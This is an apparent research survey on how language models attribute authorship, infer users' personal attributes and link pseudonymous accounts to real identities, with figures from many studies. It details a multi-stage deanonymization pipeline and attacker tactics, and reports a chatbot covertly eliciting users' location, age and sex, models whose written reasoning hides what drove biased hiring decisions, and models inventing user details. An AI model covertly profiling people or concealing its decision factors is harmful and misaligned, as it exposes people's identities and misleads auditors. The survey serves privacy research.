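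The models received one review at a time and were asked for a name, reasons and a confidence level. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%. The only open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 5.4%. These figures count names with small differences, such as a shortened first name, as correct. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%.

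The team also collected texts that appeared online after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out later but has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

| Type of text | Share that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Signed reviews in Nature-family journals | 78% |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% |
| New papers on language technology (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 31% |

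The model's stated confidence makes these results more useful to an attacker. Fable 5.2 named the correct author for 27% of the recent public texts. About a quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. Out of 1,000 texts, about 218 of the 250 more confident answers would be correct, compared with about 50 of the other 750. An attacker who ignores the less confident answers therefore keeps about four-fifths of the correct identifications and discards most of the errors.

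Peer reviews, however, are easier to attribute than most short texts. Reviewers normally assess work in their own specialty, so a review's subject narrows the list of possible writers, and most reviewers have published papers under their own names. Length probably matters too. In a separate set of 398 reviews by team members and two students, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries of other people's reviews. Only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so their personal styles may explain part of the gap.

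### Style or subject?

The models' explanations don't show whether they identify authors by style or by subject matter. Piper found many of the explanations absurd. ChatGPT, for example, said that her college essay clearly came from someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She suspects that the models pick up small habits in the prose and make up the reasons afterwards.

Subject matter clearly helps in some cases. When Carrigan, in *Ask an LLM*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page of an unpublished academic draft, the model's first clue was a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer and some of her specialist terms. Järviniemi found better evidence that style helps by shortening a 500-word English text from the end until Opus 4.7 stopped naming its author correctly. Removing one sentence lowered the score from six out of twelve to zero. That sentence had little to do with the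 topic and described, in slightly unusual English, the writer's anxiety that other people would dismiss an idea. This evidence comes from only one sentence in one text.

Miralles-González and colleagues found a way to hold the content fixed. A language model first rewrites the disputed text in a neutral style. It then sees a text by a candidate, in both the neutral and the original version, as an example of how that person writes. Finally, the researchers measure how probable the model finds the exact wording of the disputed text:

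score = log P(disputed text | its neutral version, candidate's text, neutral version of candidate's text)

The neutral version already contains most of the content, so a candidate's example raises the score mainly through its style. Suppose the neutral sentence is "The meeting was unproductive" and the original is "Well, there goes another morning." An example by someone who likes to grumble will make the original wording more probable than an example by someone who writes formally would. The candidate with the highest average score is the predicted author.

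On a PAN test in which the real author might not be among the candidates, the best version of this method was right 74.7% of the time. STAR, an earlier system trained to recognize which texts share an author, was right 59.4% of the time. The new method also did better on pairs of Reddit paragraphs about the same topic, while STAR did better on collections where topic was a stronger clue to the author. The new method used small language models that nobody had trained for attribution, so language models evidently learn a good deal about style itself.

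Simply asking a model to compare two texts worked much less well in 2024. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) tested this in *AIDBench* with opinion articles from the Guardian. To make topic misleading, they had every same-author pair cover different topics and every different-author pair cover the same one. When half of 200 pairs shared an author, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo found 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it picked were correct. When only a quarter shared an author, just 46% of its picks were correct.

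That drop came mostly from the mix of pairs. The figures imply that GPT-4-turbo wrongly matched about 18% of the different-author pairs in the first case and 22% in the second, but the second case had 150 such pairs instead of 100. Another model, Baichuan2, found 97% of the same-author pairs in the even mix by answering "same author" almost every time.

Subject matter also seems to contribute to the 2026 results. Desai and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase texts, which replaces much of the author's wording. This protected the writers only partly, because clues in the content remained. Someone trying to stay anonymous therefore can't rely on changing their style alone.

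### Searching a large pool of texts

A model can also look for other texts by the same person rather than name the author. Comparing a text with tens of thousands of others in one prompt isn't practical, so Zhang and Zhang (2026) run a tournament in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*. They first remove unlikely candidates with a program that needs less computation. Then they split the remaining texts into random groups, ask a model to pick the text in each group that most likely shares an author with the original text, and repeat with the winners. They combine the results of several runs by voting.

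With 20,000 candidates in groups of 20, the first round would take 1,000 prompts and the whole tournament only about 1,054. However, the right text has to win every round. If it had a 90% chance of winning each round, it would survive all four about 66% of the time, which is why the voting helps.

Zhang and Zhang report accuracy well above chance on anonymized reviews with tens of thousands of candidate texts. A random guess among 20,000 texts would almost never be right, so a method could be far above chance and still usually wrong. But this kind of search can expose people whom no model could name, because it needs only a second text by the same person, which may be on an account under their real name. Attackers can also match accounts by the facts people mention about themselves, as a later section describes.

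### Whose writing do models recognize?

Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that the alarm over Opus 4.7 applies only to well-known writers with a distinctive style. Claude couldn't name Mills as the author of a published post, even though Mills had blogged for more than ten years and the pasted text accidentally included the blog's title. Piper's tests partly support this argument, since Claude failed to name friends of hers who had published little under their real names.

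To measure the effect of familiarity, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only each author's name or username and asked it to rate how familiar that author was. It correctly attributed 92% of the stories by authors it rated as well known, 20% of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of the 91 stories by unknown ones. This supports Mills's view for the large majority of people, who have written little in public.

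But a model can recognize the writing of people who aren't famous. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, hardly any of whom are celebrities. Its accuracy was 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may include more programming discussions in their training data. More reasoning also helped with Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, raising accuracy from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

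A list of names barely helps a model that hasn't learned how those people write. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave open models a text and only the names of the possible authors. The most accurate model, Gemma, chose correctly 43.3% of the time among three names, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, and 8.0% of the time among fifteen, compared with 6.7%.

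Self-tests can also mislead famous writers, because some models give the same few names for almost everything. The blogger dynomight asked ten models who had written a new post, and only Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right. Five of the other eight answered Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, and several still gave his name after dynomight ruled him out in the prompt. If Alexander had run the same test on his own draft, at least half of the models might have seemed to recognize him.

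Opus 4.7 also tends to guess certain writers. Järviniemi gave it a single sentence about a topic that came up in a conversation with the writer's mother and asked who wrote it. Its most common guess was Alexander. Another blogger reported that it credited one of their posts to Piper. To interpret Piper's results, we would need to know how often the model gives her name for similar essays by other people.

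But this can't explain the results on the ICML reviews. A model that kept repeating the same few names could not have named the right author for more than half of the reviews, which were written by 3,342 different people.

### What near misses suggest

Piper also tried messages that a friend with little public writing had posted in a private chat channel. Opus 4.7 didn't name the friend, but it guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. For other passages, it guessed other mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from their social circle, so the model can recognize the circle without knowing the person.

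If she is right, a wrong answer can still contain most of the information needed to identify someone. Singling out one person in the world takes about 33 bits of information, and narrowing the search to a circle of 100 people supplies about 26 of them, leaving about 7. A model that has narrowed the search this far and has to give a name will tend to choose the circle's most published member.

A less impressive explanation is that Opus 4.7 often guesses Piper and writers near her, whoever wrote the text. Her friends would then look like near misses only because they are her friends. Mills gives roughly this explanation, that the model attributes writing from a whole niche to its best-known member. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to submit similar messages by strangers and count how often the same names came up.

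Changing a single cue gives clearer evidence that some near misses are real inferences. Rauno Arike, an Estonian who also writes on LessWrong, repeated Järviniemi's experiment with his own messages. In one version, which referred to Estonia, Opus 4.7 named Arike in seven of ten runs. When he replaced that reference with one to Finland, it named Arike in five runs and Järviniemi in five. The model was evidently combining nationality with other clues, and in a few runs it still described the writer as probably Estonian.

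Models make similar errors about AI authors. Desai and colleagues asked models which company's AI had written a text, and Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. This error is consistent with Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output.

A wrong guess can still cause harm if it names someone close to the writer. An employer who pastes an anonymous complaint into a model may get the name of the writer's closest colleague and identify the writer from that, or may blame the colleague.

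## What do models infer about the person they are talking to?

A model can often infer a user's sex, home city and approximate age from a few casual messages. It doesn't need earlier samples of the person's writing, so attribute inference affects many more people than authorship attribution. Models are less reliable about income and personality, and they sometimes state wrong guesses confidently.

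### From a sentence to a city or an age

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and it is particularly associated with Melbourne. The commute suggests that the writer lives there and isn't just visiting. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason.

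Some inferences take arithmetic. In another comment, which the researchers wrote to resemble real ones, the commenter says that watching the 1969 moon landing is their only specific memory from first grade. American children are usually about six in first grade, so the commenter was born around 1963 and would have been about 60 in 2023. The commenter also mentions being from Ohio, which suggests a birthplace but not a current home.

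Some inferences depend on knowing an obscure fact. A 23-year-old in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, the basic military training that is compulsory only for Swiss men, so the writer is probably male. A human reader may have to look this up, but a model may have learned it in training. GPT-4 was right in 84% of cases at the difficulty level where people often needed a search engine, and in 78% one level down, where cases needed more reasoning and less searching.

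### The first large test on real profiles

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, about eleven per person. Two people on the team read every profile and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4 then read the same comments and gave three guesses for each attribute.

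The model's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%, from only 40 labels). It scored 86.2% on location and 78.3% on age, where a guess within five years generally counted as correct. The human labelers had some advantages, since they could search the web and see which forum each comment came from.

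The larger difference was in time and money. Labeling took the two readers 112 hours in total, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20, so it was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. A stalker could always have studied one person's comments this closely, but few people would have had the time or money to do it for a whole forum.

The 85.5% figure covers only attributes that human readers had already inferred. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the readers inferred 1,066 of them (26%) confidently enough to count. GPT-4's correct first guesses therefore cover about 22% of all the facts. The share is probably lower for typical users, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, including many about particular cities.

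The labels were also human judgments that nobody could check with the users. When both readers labeled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on. So some of its apparent mistakes were probably ambiguous cases.

A chatbot can also ask questions to get more clues. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having one copy of GPT-4 chat casually while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. Another copy played the user and was told not to reveal these details. The first copy got 60% of locations, 50% of ages and 68% of sexes right. The result for sex is only modestly better than guessing at random, which would get about half right.

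### Checking guesses against the truth

Dating profiles allow a better check because people state their own attributes in them. In *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about 300 words from each of several hundred profiles on the dating site OKCupid. They left out profiles with words that directly indicated the writer's gender.

| Attribute | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 |
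|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (30 or under, or older) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The middle column is needed to interpret the last one. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate on sexual orientation as on age, but always answering "straight" would have been much more accurate on orientation. By these figures, at least 26% of the writers were straight people whom the model labeled gay or bisexual.

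The profiles dated from 2012, so they might have been in the training data. The researchers repeated the gender test on student essays too recent to have been included, and accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. The essays were also harder to classify because they were on set topics, whereas dating profiles are about the writer.

Later work let the model decide what to look for. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that gives a language model four roles. The first plans the work, and the second downloads a user's posts in batches of ten. The third lists personal facts, each with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The fourth adds these facts to a profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain.

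The researchers ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. It produced an average of 86 attributes per user, and more than half of all the attributes were sensitive, such as health or family troubles. One user's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, was a clue to their height. The researchers entered details from the ten most identifying profiles into LinkedIn's search filters and got fewer than five candidates for each. Location, occupation, education and gender were enough to single out one of the ten users.

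Two researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences against the Reddit posts and judged every inference with a confidence score of 4 or 5 to be correct. This shows that the posts supported those inferences but doesn't establish that they were true. Du and colleagues could check inferences against outside information for 220 Twitter accounts belonging to public figures, academics and PhD students. They masked names, places and numbers in the tweets. AutoProfiler's inferences were correct 86% to 90% of the time with GPT-4 and 89% to 91% with GPT-5, although GPT-4 itself judged the results for the public figures.

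How people use a model can matter more than which model they use. On a set of synthetic profiles, GPT-4 inferred age correctly 69% of the time and GPT-5 72% when given Staab and colleagues' single prompt. With AutoProfiler, their accuracy rose to 81% and 85%. Using GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and cost about $0.59 per Twitter account, compared with roughly an hour for a person.

### Is there a picture of the user inside the model?

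In all these tests, someone asked the model for its guess. In an ordinary conversation, the model may still infer things about the user without being asked and adapt its answers accordingly. Researchers call these inferences the user model and look for them in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers record the activations for many conversations in which they know, say, whether the user is over 40. They then fit one weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the answer:

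p(over 40) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, with weights 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. The best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. The team then showed the probes' readings to 19 people as they chatted with the model. After six turns, the readings were correct 78% of the time, averaged over the attributes.

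The researchers could also change the internal value by shifting the activations in the direction associated with another kind of user. This changed the model's answers even when the wording of the request stayed the same. Changing the value for socioeconomic status altered the flights the model suggested for a trip to Hawaii and, in the user study, shortened its itinerary for a vacation in the Maldives.

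Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the probes' high accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. Garg trained an ordinary classifier on short sequences of characters or words from the same conversations, without using Llama's activations. It was 92% to 98% accurate, about the same as the probes. A language model had written the training conversations while playing users with given attributes, so the text itself revealed those attributes.

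Probes trained on obvious cues also work poorly on real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit hint about the user. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on real conversations, where 1 is a perfect score.

Holmov and colleagues started from the model's own inferences. They gave it a conversation and asked multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their gender or continent. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model, which received the questions but not the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. The second copy had no other information about the user, so the 128 numbers must have contained the information behind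 its answers.

Editing those numbers changed the targeted answer 78% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. This is better evidence of a user model than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the information affects what the model does. The edits were not very precise, and also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Changing the user's inferred intent altered whether the model refused the same harmful request. All three models in the study were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

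### Different treatment without a word about it

The attributes a model infers about people can affect its hiring decisions even when no one edits its activations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants. Each resume came in versions that differed only in a cue to race or sex, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

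With a bare prompt, the models treated versions of an application almost equally, whatever the applicant's race or gender. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favored Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing language about diversity from the description of Meta, one of the companies, made little difference to these gaps.

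A name is a fairly direct cue, so Karvonen and Marks also tried a subtler one. They removed identifying details from the resumes and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges.

They might have been responding to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. To test this, Karvonen and Marks found the direction in the activations that separated Black from White people in a different set of examples, then neutralized it:

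v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the race direction (with length 1), and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages 1, the formula moves every resume to 2 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. This greatly reduced the preference for the Black colleges, so much of that preference probably came from inferred race. The remaining bias was below 2.5 points in every test.

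The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the cue to race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either attribute, so the true rate of such mentions is probably below about 5%. They suggest that a model can decide on a resume without needing to reason in writing, then produce a plausible justification that leaves out what influenced the decision. Auditors who read only the reasoning would therefore miss the bias.

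Comparing decisions is a better way to find such influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated way to do this for hiring, loans and university admissions. The method changes one feature of an application at a time and tests whether the decisions differ by more than chance. A bias counts as unstated if the model largely leaves the feature out of its reasoning.

The same lack of disclosure seems to extend beyond hiring. Holmov and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which frontier models changed their behavior based on who they inferred the user was, but rarely mentioned it.

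### What stored context adds

Many assistants now keep information between conversations, so a model may have far more evidence about a user than the current message contains. A user's saved links might include a town's school calendar, a diabetes forum and a nurses' union. None of these links describes the user, but together they suggest a parent who works as a nurse, lives in that town and has diabetes or a relative with it.

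*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examines 2,050 entries in the ChatGPT memories of 80 people. The system created 96% of them without the user asking. About 28% contained personal data as defined by European privacy law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16%, about four entries per person, went further, though such entries can still be true.

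Entries that each reveal little can reveal more when combined. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a way to track this. After every five sessions, a model receives only the accumulated summaries of past conversations and chooses a value for each of 24 attributes, or "undetermined" if it has no basis for one. The paper also describes a self-reinforcing loop in agents with long-term memory, where one disclosure leads to another. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that such combinations can also reveal things users do not expect.

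A stored profile can also leak through an assistant's actions. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) concerns outsiders who infer details about a user from the choices that user's agent makes. For instance, if an agent books only hotels with step-free access, the hotels may infer that its user has a disability.

### Wrong guesses

Many wrong inferences are stereotypes. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, then asks for a fact box like those beside Wikipedia biographies. The model fills in "Male". This may be the more likely answer, but it is wrong for women who lift weights.

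Accuracy can also differ between groups. In Chen and colleagues' user study, the readings were correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, though with only 19 participants, that gap could be due to chance. By contrast, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality from Facebook posts, their errors on several traits were smaller for women and younger people. The estimates were poor overall. Their average correlation with people's own questionnaire scores was 0.29, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people.

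Confidence scores would limit the damage if they were well calibrated, meaning answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. *Language Models Model Us* measured this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. On a question with two possible answers, a 50/50 guess always scores 0.5. Putting 95% on the right answer scores 0.005, and putting 95% on the wrong one scores 1.805, so a few confident errors can outweigh many correct answers.

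When inferring age, GPT-3.5 was right more often than the baseline (66% compared with 53%), but its Brier score was slightly worse (0.53 compared with 0.50). When the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often it was right, the score improved to 0.31, while accuracy hardly changed. Someone using a model to profile many people could make the same correction if they had enough cases where the answer was known, but an ordinary chatbot user sees only the original confidence.

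About 98% of AutoProfiler's inferences on Reddit had a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, so the scores barely separated strong inferences from weak ones.

Newer models still invent details about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested twelve models for this, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also had the models audit their own inferences and found the audits misleading, so asking an assistant whether it has made unfounded assumptions is not a reliable check.

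A wrong inference does more harm when the model acts on it and the user can't see it. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces their unfounded fears. They trained a separate decoder to read such inferences from a model's activations, which worked better than asking the model directly. Without such a tool, someone whom a model wrongly takes to be malicious could be refused an answer that another person would get, and would have no way to correct the mistake.

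## Can models link pseudonymous accounts to real people?

Models can identify many pseudonymous people who have written a lot about themselves and also have a public profile under their real name. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested this with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they already knew. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles, then gave the profiles to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and choose its own next steps. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%). Its precision was 90%, so it must also have misidentified about 25 others.

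The agent infers where a person lives, what they do for work and what interests them, then searches the web for someone who fits. It doesn't need to recognize their writing style, so even people who have published almost nothing are at risk if a staff page or résumé somewhere matches what they wrote.

The agent's success depended on what people wrote about. It identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit and got five wrong. On a Reddit forum about software careers, it identified only 9 of 36 users, with one error. Many of the others had discussed the industry without mentioning an employer or a project.

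### Matching accounts in four stages

Investigating users one by one takes many web searches. To cover a whole site, Lermen and colleagues also developed a method that compares two collections of accounts to find people who appear in both. They call its stages extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extract stage, a language model reads each account's posts and lists distinctive details that are unlikely to change, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. The Netflix attack didn't need this step because the ratings were already in a table.

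The search stage turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing these lists takes little computation, so a program can quickly pick the 15 or 100 most similar candidates out of many thousands.

A model then reads the shortlist and picks the best match. In some tests it could also reject all the candidates, and a stronger model checked its choice. This reasoning stage can use details that overall similarity misses. In an invented example from the paper, someone rates a film 7 out of 10 and praises one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate rates the film 8 and likes the visuals. Another rates it 6 but praises the same actor in the same scene, and the model picks that candidate.

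Calibration ranks the proposed matches by how likely each is to be correct, so an attacker can discard the weak ones. The model may give each match a confidence score, or it may compare matches in pairs, the way a tournament ranks chess players. The tournament method needs many targets at once, so it suits someone searching a whole site better than someone pursuing one person.

To measure what the stages add, the researchers split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, leaving out a year in between. The task was to find each user's later set among 10,000 candidates, half of which were decoys. In the table, recall at 90% precision is the share of users an attacker identifies when keeping only the most confident matches, one in ten of which is wrong.

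| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method (forums each user posted in) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Extract, search and reason | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| All four stages | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The search stage ranked the right candidate first for about 60% of users and in the top 15 for about 80%, so the reasoning stage had many misses to correct. Calibration nearly doubled recall at 99% precision without finding new matches, because a better ranking lets the attacker discard errors while keeping more correct matches.

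### From LinkedIn to 89,000 forum accounts

In the most realistic of the large tests, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles with real names and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

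At 99% precision, these percentages correspond to about one person for the classical method, 43 for search and 445 with reasoning. The classical method adapted the Netflix attack to compare employers, schools, cities and programming languages. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people but gave no reliable way to tell which of its answers were correct.

The 45.1% figure is less exact than it looks. In a separate analysis of pool size, the same paper reports 33.0% for the same number of candidates at the same precision. At 99% precision, an attacker who makes 445 correct matches can make only four or five wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes can change the result a lot.

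Part of the gap between the methods comes from the information each received. The classical method was limited to 332 possible attributes, while the models read summaries that could include anything a person had mentioned.

### How much a person has to reveal

A test on Reddit film forums compared the language models with the classical method more fairly by giving both the same information. It used 9,781 users who had posted in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. A model extracted the films each user discussed, with approximate dates and ratings estimated from the tone. The language models again did better, but they identified only 8.5% of users at 90% precision.

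| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

A few opinions about films reveal much less in conversation than they did in Netflix's records, where two ratings with accurate dates singled out 68% of subscribers. Reddit histories split in two were easier to match because each half contained at least 100 comments on any subject, including work, family and home town.

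The same matching problem arises when people send prompts to a chatbot through a service that hides their identity, because the company behind the model may already hold older conversations under their names. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with more than 175,000 conversations by over 25,000 users. The benchmark varies how many earlier conversations the company can identify and how recent they are.

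### What happens in a larger candidate pool

More candidates mean more people who resemble the target by chance. Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller random samples of the Hacker News accounts and measured recall at 90% precision:

| Candidate pool | Search and reasoning | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
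| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |

The extrapolation assumes that every tenfold increase in the pool costs the same number of percentage points. For search with reasoning, the fitted line is:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

Here *N* is the number of candidates. For a million, log₁₀(*N*) is 6, so the result is 98.35 − 53.28, or about 45%. A similar line for the split Reddit histories gives about 35%.

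The LinkedIn estimate for a million accounts is plausible because that is only about eleven times the largest pool tested. Recall could fall twice as fast over that last step and still be about 36%. The Reddit estimate is weaker because it rests on three pool sizes and extrapolates to a pool a hundred times the largest. Lermen and colleagues call it coarse and advise large margins of error. They also extrapolate the LinkedIn result to 100 million accounts and get 27%, but the data don't show that the trend stays linear that far. The corresponding line for search alone gives negative recall, which is impossible, before the pool reaches 10 million accounts.

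The shortlist is one reason the trend might not hold in a larger pool. More similar accounts may push the right one out of the top 100, and the reasoning stage can only choose from the shortlist. An attacker could lengthen the shortlist, but that would cost more.

How hard it is to identify someone also depends on who the extra candidates are. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether open models could pick a paper's author from five researchers, given only the title and abstract. When the wrong options were experts on closely related topics, recall was 61% or 51%, depending on which database the experts came from. The task was easiest when the wrong options came from unrelated fields. So a person may be harder to identify among a thousand engineers at their own company than among a million people with nothing in common with them.

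Most accounts on a large site have no counterpart in the attacker's list, which lowers precision. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart, their method would find about 9% of them at 90% precision. This estimate goes well beyond what they tested. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a counterpart and the method would find nine, so 90% precision would allow only one false match. The test included 5,000 accounts without a counterpart. Even if none of them produced a false match, the true rate of false matches could easily be one in 2,000, which would mean about 500 false matches among the million accounts, alongside the nine correct ones.

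### People who were not hiding

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overestimate how well models can identify people who want to stay anonymous. To check the models' answers, they needed people who had connected their own accounts. The Hacker News users in the LinkedIn test had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages, so they probably wrote more freely about their jobs than someone hiding their identity would.

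The researchers' artificial anonymization doesn't remove this difference. They deleted names, personal websites and account handles, but kept universities, local businesses and colleagues' names. A careful pseudonymous writer might never have mentioned those details.

Splitting one account in two avoids the need for linked profiles but has a similar flaw, because a person with a single account has no reason to keep its first half separate from its second. Lermen and colleagues argue that their methods probably generalize because they worked in several settings. This argument is only partly convincing, because nobody in those settings was trying to keep the two profiles apart.

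Training data is another possible problem, since the researchers suspect that most models have seen Hacker News and Reddit in training, though not LinkedIn. They argue that memorization can't fully explain the results because more reasoning improved them. But Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning also helps models name authors without any search, so the improvement doesn't rule out memorization. Whether the models rely on memorization hardly matters to someone who posts on those sites, since a real attacker could use the same models.

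### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic had an AI tool interview 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI at work. The company published the transcripts after redacting some details, including names. It took a researcher one day to report that some of the scientists were identifiable.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes how an AI agent helped match redacted interviews with scientists to their publications. The interviewer had asked each scientist to explain a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more details. A model selected the 24 transcripts that seemed to discuss published work, and an agent searched the web for matching publications. Li compared the strongest candidates with the transcripts by hand and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which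 identify the scientist because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33 scientists, or 27%. They also give the result as 9 of the 125 scientists in the dataset, or 7%. They checked the matches by hand and caution that no list of participants exists to confirm them.

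Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six scientists. In one case, the agent matched the interviewee's description of their research philosophy to almost the same wording on a public profile. Neither Ko and colleagues nor Li published names, so the papers don't show whether they identified the same six people.

Two later studies searched all 1,250 transcripts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counted 53 as identifiable, including cases that led to a small group, such as the coauthors of a paper. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) required an agent to name the same person in at least three of four runs, and 43 transcripts met that standard. An initial run had produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the agent had found the published dataset instead of a person.

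Repeating a search removes answers that come up by chance, but a wrong person who fits the description well may come up every time. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 named the wrong Finn in 17 of 30 runs on Järviniemi's messages. Li's manual checks are stronger evidence because Li compared methods, timelines and the makeup of research teams. Most of the six matches are probably right, but only the participants or Anthropic could confirm them.

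### Two tests with known answers

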